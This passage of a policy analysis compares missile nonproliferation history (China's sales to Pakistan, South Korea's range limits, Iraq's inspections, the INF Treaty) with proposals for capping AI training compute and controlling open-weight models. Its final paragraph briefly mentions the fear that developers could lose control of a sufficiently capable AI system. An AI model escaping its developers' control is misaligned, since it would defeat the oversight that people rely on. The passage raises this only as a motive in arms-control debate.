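The 1993 sanctions punished China for supplying Category II items, although complete missiles had reached Pakistan nine months earlier. The Clinton administration took until 2000 to determine that Pakistan had the missiles. It then waived the heavier Category I sanctions for them in return for a new promise from China.

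China's promises were also vague. In 1996 the State Department said that China had committed to both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate report of 2000 said the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. Without the annex, a seller can decide for itself which items the guidelines cover. In 2002 China published its own list, modelled on the MTCR's, but its regulations did not include a strong presumption of denial.

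China often treated restraint on missiles as something to trade for concessions on Taiwan. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China pulled out of talks on arms sales to the Middle East. China delivered the M-11s to Pakistan two months later, although Kan thinks it had probably already planned the delivery. In 2002 a Chinese official called American arms sales to Taiwan "also a kind of proliferation".

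In 2004 China applied to join the regime. China Daily's *China seeks non-proliferation group status* (2004) quotes a government spokesman as saying that both sides attached great significance to their two rounds of talks. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, favoured letting China in. He thought China wanted to launch American satellites again, take part in the International Space Station and gain market economy status, which would lower tariffs on its goods. Joint space projects would also have given Chinese firms something to lose. Opponents, as summarised by Kan, expected membership to shield China from some sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions.

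Early in 2004, Arms Control Today quoted a State Department spokesman who saw "progress by China". In the weeks before members met in Seoul that October, the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for spreading missile technology. The members did not reach a consensus to admit China, and a US official told Arms Control Today that the Chinese were "not there yet" (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). According to SpaceNews, members avoided any active discussion of the application at their next plenary, in 2005. China is still not a member.

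China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, suggests that joining the MTCR might not have stopped its missile exports. China applied to the group in January 2004. On 5 May it signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma, and on 28 May the group admitted it. The group's rules would have prohibited the reactor, but they exempted contracts signed before a country joined. China later agreed to supply two more reactors at Chashma and claimed the same exemption for them. Zaborsky supported China's bid to join the MTCR but expected it to interpret the missile rules just as narrowly.

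### Whether pressure changed China's conduct

China kept selling missile technology, but the trade moved to components, materials and technical help, which are harder to detect and easier for a government to blame on private companies. American intelligence reported that Chinese firms helped Pakistan move towards serial production of its own solid-fuel missiles. NTI knows of no further sale like that of the DF-3s, although later press reports of a second missile deal with Saudi Arabia contradict this.

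That help may have benefited Pakistan more than the 34 M-11s did, because a country that has learned to make missiles can replace those it uses and build better ones. *U.S. Says Pakistan Developing Long-Range Missiles* (Davenport and Kimball, 2025) reports that in December 2024 an American official accused Pakistan of work that could eventually let it strike the United States. Washington imposed sanctions on four Pakistani organisations, more than 30 years after it first punished Chinese companies for supplying the country.

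Specialists disagree about how well the sanctions on Chinese companies worked. Zaborsky thought they had little effect because most of these companies did no business with Americans. But by 2006 several sanctioned companies were seeking American training in export controls, which Kan takes as a sign that the sanctions had hurt them.

US sanctions had some effect on a company that wanted legitimate foreign business, but apparently not on a trader who could do without it. The company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, launched satellites for foreign customers and had an office in the United States. It set up a compliance programme, and Washington lifted one set of sanctions on it in 2008. The trader, Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, sold missile-related goods to Iran through companies with many names. The United States first sanctioned one of these companies in 2004, and a decade later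 a congressional committee was still asking for a report on his repeated transfers.

The United States did not apply its strongest penalties in full because they would have blocked too much trade. In 2003 it banned imports from Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company. An American rule treats much of Chinese state industry as a single "person", so the ban could have extended to about $12 billion of other imports, by one estimate. The Bush administration exempted those goods for a year, repeatedly extended the exemption and made it permanent in 2007.

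The prospect of joining the regime probably helped persuade China to bring its control list into line with the MTCR's, but that incentive was much weaker after 2004. Relations with Washington seem to have mattered more. China issued nuclear export rules in 1997 and missile rules in 2002, each time shortly before a summit. This pressure led China to improve its laws and stop openly selling large missiles to Pakistan, but it did not stop Chinese companies from supplying the programmes that the regime was meant to slow.

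### North Korea and the drone sellers

North Korea had no such relationship to protect, and missiles were among the few things it could sell for hard currency. It taught Egypt to build Scuds, and its Nodong missile became Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri. In December 2002 Spanish and American forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scuds to Yemen, then let it continue because no international law prohibited the sale.

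Five months later President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to intercept such cargoes. China stayed out, arguing that interceptions might go beyond international law, although an American official credited it with helping to block chemicals bound for North Korea. Russia voted for the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea from 2006, but in 2025 it received North Korean arms while it was a permanent member of the Council and a member of the MTCR.

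Of the three main rivals to American drone makers, only China sells under clearly looser rules, though American officials often blame outsiders for taking the drone market too. Turkey is a member of the regime, and Israel, though outside it, follows the guidelines under an understanding with the United States. A visiting MTCR delegation discussed autonomous drones with Israel in 2018. China's regulations lack a strong presumption of denial, so its officials can approve the sale of a drone that carries 500 kg over 300 km without treating it as a rare exception.

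Outside suppliers equipped their own customers, and their competition also helped to loosen the rules inside the regime. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* argues that the United States had constrained itself, and welcomes its decision to reinterpret the guidelines, provided that robust safeguards accompany drone sales.

### Selling a missile and publishing a model

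None of the sources on missile sales compares them with publishing an AI model, so the comparison is an inference. China had to build each of the 34 M-11s, which went to one army that can fire each only once. Copies of a published model cost almost nothing to make, and the developer cannot recall them. Any government, company or criminal group with an internet connection can get one, including those to which no state would knowingly sell a weapon.

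Most of the methods that the United States used on China would fail against published AI models. Those methods assumed a series of sales, in which Washington could detect one, threaten penalties and extract a promise about the next. After a developer publishes a model, a promise can apply only to later models. If a government took eight years to establish what had happened, as the Clinton administration did with the M-11s, the model would be long out of date.

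Users still need computers to run a published model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example fills one terabyte. A common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips could hold one copy, whereas training the model took 25,000 chips for 116 days. Chip controls could therefore stop many countries from repeating the training run but could hardly stop anyone from using the published model.

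The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka left out models that companies have not released, so the gap with the best models overall is larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap wider than Raschka's three months in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worry governments most.

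Suppose the leading closed developers accepted a cap at their present level and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, did not. At its current pace, Moonshot would catch up in about three months and then publish a better model than the cap allowed the others to train. It might take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and their models' answers, and would have less to learn once the leaders stopped. The MTCR has lasted almost four decades without China, but a training cap that left out a leading open-weight developer might still lose its purpose within a year.

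The United States has open-weight developers too. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the best available open model would be Amazon's, which by Raschka's figures is only about three months behind Moonshot's. An agreement would therefore need a rule on publication for its own members as well as a way to bring in outsiders.

### Exemptions for published technology

The MTCR annex exempts technology in the public domain, and China has proposed a similar exemption for AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls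 would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and APIs.

China's exemption for published models gives up more control than the MTCR's exemption, because published weights are a finished product, while a published rocket design is only instructions. It therefore leaves some of the most capable technology on the list uncontrolled.

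It is unclear how Chinese officials would apply simplified licensing before a model becomes public. If a developer needs permission to publish its weights, Beijing could hold back a dangerous model, which the United States cannot do under its export rules for published models. If the licensing is a formality, a company could escape the controls by publishing. China's 2002 missile regulations left a similar uncertainty, because they gave officials the power to refuse an export but set no strong presumption that they would.

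The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. With registration, the government would at least know what its companies were sending abroad, which Beijing sometimes claimed not to know about missile parts.

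### Chips as pressure on an outside supplier

The United States can also limit what an outside developer is able to train. Chinese companies had avoided its chip export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

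Other buyers have found it easier to get chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, organisations in the UAE have been able to apply since July 2026 to join a list of approved recipients, and American officials have 30 days to decide. Approval can cover advanced computing equipment, and it also makes it easier to obtain drones below the limits of 500 kg and 300 km. The United States is applying the kind of buyer-based rule to chips that critics of the MTCR want for missiles.

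The new rule on remote access may hurt Moonshot badly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the company expects the gap between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses the overseas chips entirely. Suppose each new release is three months behind the best closed models and those keep improving. Just before its replacement arrived, Moonshot's latest model would be about nine months behind with a release every six months, and about 15 months behind with one a year.

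Denying chips in advance suits AI better than punishing a company after it has published a model. Chip denial is more like the embargo on guidance equipment that delayed the Condor II than the sanctions over the M-11. It also shares the embargo's limits, because other developers can still publish models and the denial gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

The rule also gives Moonshot no reason to keep its models private. The licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power, so the company cannot regain access by agreeing to withhold its weights. The missile sanctions did offer such an exchange, and China repeatedly accepted it, though it kept its side poorly. A government that wanted Moonshot to respect a training cap would need to offer chips in return and check what the company trained on them before it published anything.

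## Limits on what a state may build for itself

The MTCR restricts exports but does not limit what its members build for themselves. Some states, however, have faced limits on the missiles they could build. The United States made such a limit a condition of joining the regime, South Korea accepted one in return for American technology, the UN Security Council imposed one on Iraq after the Gulf War, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one by treaty. These limits are the closest missile precedents for a cap on AI training.

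### The price of joining the regime

The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) set three conditions for American support for a new member. The applicant had to accept international standards against the spread of weapons, police its own exports properly and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". According to the Arms Control Association, the last condition covered Category I ballistic missiles and applied to every applicant except the recognised nuclear-weapon states. This was American policy, not a rule of the regime, but members admit new states only by consensus, so the United States could block any applicant that refused.

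In return, new members could buy controlled parts for civilian rockets, if American officials approved each sale. They could expect much less help with military missiles. Van Diepen writes that the United States generally exported only to the French and British strategic missile programmes, which it had supported before 1987.

Brazil accepted these terms and kept its satellite launcher. Argentina had joined too early to benefit from them, and South Africa had already closed its launcher programme. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed old Soviet missiles. None of these countries gave up a modern missile force that it relied on for defence.

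States with more to lose obtained exceptions. Russia kept its long-range missiles, and Ukraine asked for similar treatment. As a successor to the Soviet Union, Ukraine already could not have ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, but it wanted to keep making those with ranges of 300 to 500 km. Bowen reports that Ukraine's security chief said the country had promised the United States only that it would not sell them. The Arms Control Association's *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* describes Ukraine's choice between accepting the American terms, which would improve its space industry's prospects, and staying outside as an adherent, with the right to develop some military missiles but fewer foreign partners.

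In March 1998 the United States stopped objecting to Ukraine keeping its hundreds of Scuds, and Ukraine joined the regime that year. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ukraine Keeps Missiles, Agrees Not to Sell Turbines to Iran* (1998) reports that Ukraine also dropped a sale of turbines for an Iranian nuclear reactor during a visit by the American secretary of state. The United States obtained a concession on nuclear trade instead of one on missiles.

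Three of the six most recent members, Ukraine, South Korea and India, joined with permission to keep or build missiles at or above the regime's limits. Since January 2025, American policy has allowed officials to support some members' own Category I missiles, the kind that applicants once had to give up.

### South Korea's guidelines, 1979 to 2021

South Korea ended a nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, but its 1978 missile test suggested that it might still want a way to deliver a bomb. In 1979 it agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg, and the United States provided technology for its missile programme in exchange. North Korea had not yet tested a Scud, and Bowen writes that 180 km was thought to be the longest range South Korea needed to defend itself.

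| Date | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American technology in return for a limit |
| January 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | North Korea's missiles, and entry into the MTCR |
| October 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter ranges | Two North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| Late 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
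| July 2020 | 800 km | None | Solid-fuel launchers for surveillance satellites |
| May 2021 | None | None | The two governments ended the guidelines |

The first revision took years. Washington wanted full information about South Korea's missile programme and worried about how China, Japan and North Korea would react. By 1997 the two sides had broadly agreed on 300 km, which may be why Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) dates the change to that year. Yang, in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*, dates it to January 2001. South Korea joined the MTCR soon afterwards. The new limits had the same figures as Category I, so the regime's export threshold also became a ceiling on what South Korea could build.

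In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) explains that Seoul then sought longer-range missiles so that it could strike back without relying on American forces. Seoul had hoped for a range of 1,000 km, enough to reach almost all of North Korea from the southern island of Jeju, but got 800 km, enough to reach all of it from the city of Daegu.

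The 2012 agreement also allowed heavier payloads on missiles with shorter ranges. For example, a missile could carry 1,000 kg if its range was no more than 500 km, or 2,000 kg if its range was no more than 300 km (Masterson, 2020, *South Korea Tests New Missile*). Some nonproliferation experts objected that the United States was making an exception to the MTCR, since it had helped strengthen the programme it was now allowing to expand.

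Removing the payload limit in 2017 made the range limit much weaker. In March 2020 South Korea tested the Hyunmoo-4, which analysts believe can carry about 2,000 kg to 800 km. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that with half that payload it would fly more than 1,000 km. The missile complied with the guidelines only because its range was measured with a heavy warhead. Measured with the 500 kg payload used by the MTCR, its range would have been well over the 800 km limit.

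The 2020 revision covered space launchers. Seoul wanted satellites to watch North Korea, and its deputy national security adviser said launching a small one on a liquid-fuelled rocket was like delivering a bowl of noodles with a ten-ton truck. Large solid-fuel motors are also useful in missiles, but by then the Hyunmoo-4 was the more immediate concern.

The guidelines lasted 42 years, and South Korea seems to have kept to them. They ended because they restricted only one side. As North Korea built missiles and nuclear weapons, the United States found it harder to justify limiting its ally's missiles. American interests changed too. Vaddi and Craft write in a 2025 CSIS commentary that Washington now encourages South Korea to take on more of its own defence.

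### Iraq's 150 km limit

After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. If Iraq disarmed, it could expect the Council to lift economic sanctions. UN inspectors worked in the country until December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix.

The inspectors also limited how Iraq designed and built its missiles, which made it harder to turn a legal missile into an illegal one. In 1994 they limited the missiles' diameter to less than 600 mm. They thought Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on a missile that narrow, since its earlier warhead design needed 800 mm, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In 1997 they banned the use of engines from certain air defence missiles. They also limited propellant mixers to 210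 litres. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) notes that, as a result, Iraq had to mix five batches to fill one motor for its solid-fuel Al Fatah missile, and that it had trouble making these motors.

The main test of the range limit was the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile 760 mm wide that used the engine of the Soviet SA-2. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council in January that the Al Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 km and the Al Fatah up to 161 km. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003), an Associated Press report, says the Al Samoud 2 exceeded 150 km on 13 of 40 test flights. Iraq had declared these results itself, and argued that the missile would not fly as far with a full warhead and guidance system. Aaron Karp, a missile specialist, told the Associated Press that the Iraqis "have a point".

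UNMOVIC asked outside experts to assess what the missile could do. According to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, they came from the United States, Germany, Britain, Russia, China, France and Ukraine. They met for two days in February. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported that the experts had unanimously concluded from data Iraq had supplied that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. The missile was therefore illegal. The experts needed more information to reach a conclusion about the Al Fatah.

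Blix gave Iraq until 1 March to start destroying the missiles, and it did. UN News' *UN inspectors supervise destruction of more banned Iraqi missiles* reports that 72 had been destroyed by mid-March, when the inspectors were about to leave. In June, Blix (2003), in *Statement by UNMOVIC Executive Chair Hans Blix*, said that 50 of 75 deployed missiles had been destroyed, but that half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* notes that the UN's figures differ. The higher figure may include missiles that had not yet reached the army.

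An extra 33 km made little military difference, and a former inspector told the Associated Press that it was not "particularly worrisome". The missile's diameter mattered more. UNMOVIC later concluded that the wider body had room for two SA-2 engines side by side, which could have taken the missile much farther if Iraq had also lengthened the propellant tanks and improved the guidance. The Washington Institute notes that India's Prithvi missile uses two such engines and flies 250 km. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was trying to build a two-engine missile.

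Inspections in Iraq showed that outsiders can check a numerical limit on a state's own missiles. In 11 weeks, UNMOVIC carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites. American and British reports had suggested, based on satellite photographs, that Iraq might be developing missiles with ranges above 600 miles, but inspectors who entered the buildings found no violations. On-site inspection can therefore protect a state from a false accusation as well as expose a real breach.

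However, Iraq accepted this level of access only after losing a war, living under sanctions for more than a decade and facing the threat of another invasion. In a March speech reproduced by Al-Bab, a website on Arab affairs, Blix called the destruction of the missiles "a substantial measure of disarmament". The United States and its allies invaded later that month. A government considering similar inspections could reasonably doubt that cooperation would keep it safe.

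### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missiles in December 1987, eight months after the MTCR became public. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned them from possessing, building or testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It covered both conventional and nuclear missiles and set no payload limit. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

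Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent presence outside one missile factory in each country. A total ban made their work easier, because one prohibited missile was enough to prove a violation. The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001, although the ban had no end date.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km, slightly less than an older model, because it had a heavier warhead. American officials said Russia had flown it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. They believed the two kinds of test together had allowed Russia to develop a ground-launched missile with an illegal range.

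Russia displayed the missile and its launch canister in January 2019, but the United States and its allies stayed away, saying a display could not prove the missile's range. No inspectors had the right to examine the missile or its test data, and the treaty had no panel like the one that judged the Al Samoud 2. The United States withdrew in August 2019. It also objected that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built large numbers of missiles in the forbidden range.

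The treaty removed a class of weapons from two rivals' arsenals for about three decades, which is far more than the MTCR attempted. It failed after a dispute over the range of a single missile. By then, the means of settling such disputes had lapsed, and a third power had gained from staying outside the treaty.

### How the four bargains compare

| Limit | Who was bound | What they received | How others checked | What ended or weakened it |
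|---|---|---|---|---|
| US membership policy, from 1993 | Most new MTCR members | Membership and access to launch technology | Diplomacy and intelligence, without regular inspections | Exceptions for states with more to give up |
| South Korea's guidelines, 1979–2021 | South Korea | American missile technology | Information shared with Washington | North Korea's weapons and changing American interests |
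| Iraq's 150 km limit, from 1991 | Iraq | The prospect of an end to sanctions | Inspections, flight data and expert calculations | The invasion of 2003 interrupted enforcement |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later its successors | The same limit on the other side | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | A disputed missile, and China's freedom to build |

A training cap between rival AI powers would most resemble the INF Treaty, because each state would accept it mainly to restrain the other. South Korea's example suggests that such a cap would come under pressure if an important rival did not join, even if every member obeyed it. Inspections would also have to continue for as long as the cap was in force.

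The limits on diameter and mixers in Iraq may have a counterpart in AI hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that enforce a ceiling on operations, and clusters that can connect only to a fixed set of other chips. They note that regulatory proposals often also set a threshold for a cluster's speed, such as 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, a cluster of that speed would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while one a tenth as fast would take 290 days. As with the secondary limits in Iraq, a limit on speed would give inspectors more time to notice a violation of the main limit.

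### What a state gives up under a training cap

Almost any government can already use models close to the best, because the leading open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones available to the public. A cap at the present level would leave those models in place, so under the draft agreements that propose one, a state would mainly give up what its developers would have built next. The comparison with missiles and the estimates that follow are inferences.

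The loss in capability grows with time. At the rates assumed earlier, a year's progress is worth a 45-fold increase in compute without a cap but only a tenfold one under a fixed cap, so the state falls behind where it would have been by:

lag = time under the cap × (1 − ln 10 ÷ ln 45) ≈ 0.4 × time under the cap

If governments instead lowered the cap tenfold a year, capability would stay about the same and the lag would grow by a year each year.

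| Time under the cap | Lag with a fixed cap | Lag with a cap lowered tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 9 months | 24 months |
| 3 years | 14 months | 36 months |

A state with leading AI companies would also give up part of their commercial position. These companies can charge for access partly because their models are better than the free ones. Under a universal cap, followers would catch up, and customers would have less reason to pay for the best model. The companies would save the cost of ever larger training runs, but their states would still give up more than states without such companies. They might ask for something in return, as Ukraine did.

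A third loss is insurance against cheating. Continuing to train larger models keeps a state from falling far behind a rival that secretly does the same. Once the state stops, it must discover a breach before it can start to catch up. Suppose a rival secretly starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 290 days on 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier. If the other state finds out after 100 days and immediately starts an equal run, it finishes 100 days after the rival. The lag is roughly the time it takes to detect the breach, provided that the state has kept enough chips and trained staff.

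South Korea kept its missile engineers and factories working under its limits, and it tested the Hyunmoo-4 little more than two years after the payload limit ended. A state that kept large clusters for running existing models could resume training much faster. But its rivals could do the same, so the chips that would let a state respond quickly to a breach would also make it easier to commit one. The ability to resume quickly would offer little protection if detection took as long as it did under the INF Treaty, where years of argument followed the first accusation.

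Supporters of a cap can argue that a state would give up only a short lead that it was likely to lose anyway. After a year under a fixed cap, it would be about five months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is not much more than the current gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones. It could keep using every existing model, and its rivals would be equally restricted.

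But if a state's next model would be only slightly better than one its rivals can download, agreeing not to train it is a small sacrifice that adds little to the rivals' security, so they have little reason to offer anything in exchange. Central European governments gave up their ageing Scuds fairly easily, whereas Ukraine valued its missiles more and refused. The cap would also do less for public safety, since most of the capabilities that worried governments would already be available.

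The reply is right about the first months, but both arguments depend on how long the cap lasts and whether governments lower it. After three years, the lag would be 14 months under a fixed cap and three years under one that governments lowered to keep pace with better methods. The longer lag would give other states much more reason to value the restraint, and the state accepting it much more reason to demand inspections. Governments can't promise their own companies that a cap will be a trivial burden and also promise rivals that they will benefit greatly from it.

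The benefit could still exceed the sacrifice if a small improvement made a model much more dangerous. The Al Samoud 2 was 760 mm wide, only 40 mm short of what Iraq's old nuclear warhead design required, so a modest change in size could have mattered far more than the extra 33 km of range. A cap just below a similar jump in the danger of AI models would prevent a great deal of harm while sacrificing little, but researchers cannot yet predict from training compute where such a jump will come.

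A government might also fear its own next model. Some people want a training cap because they expect developers to lose control of a sufficiently capable AI system, whereas no state gave up a missile because it thought the missile might act against its owner. A government that shared this fear would not see giving up the model as much of a sacrifice, and would care more about proof that nobody else was building one than about compensation. Other governments would treat the cap as ordinary arms control and expect compensation for accepting it.
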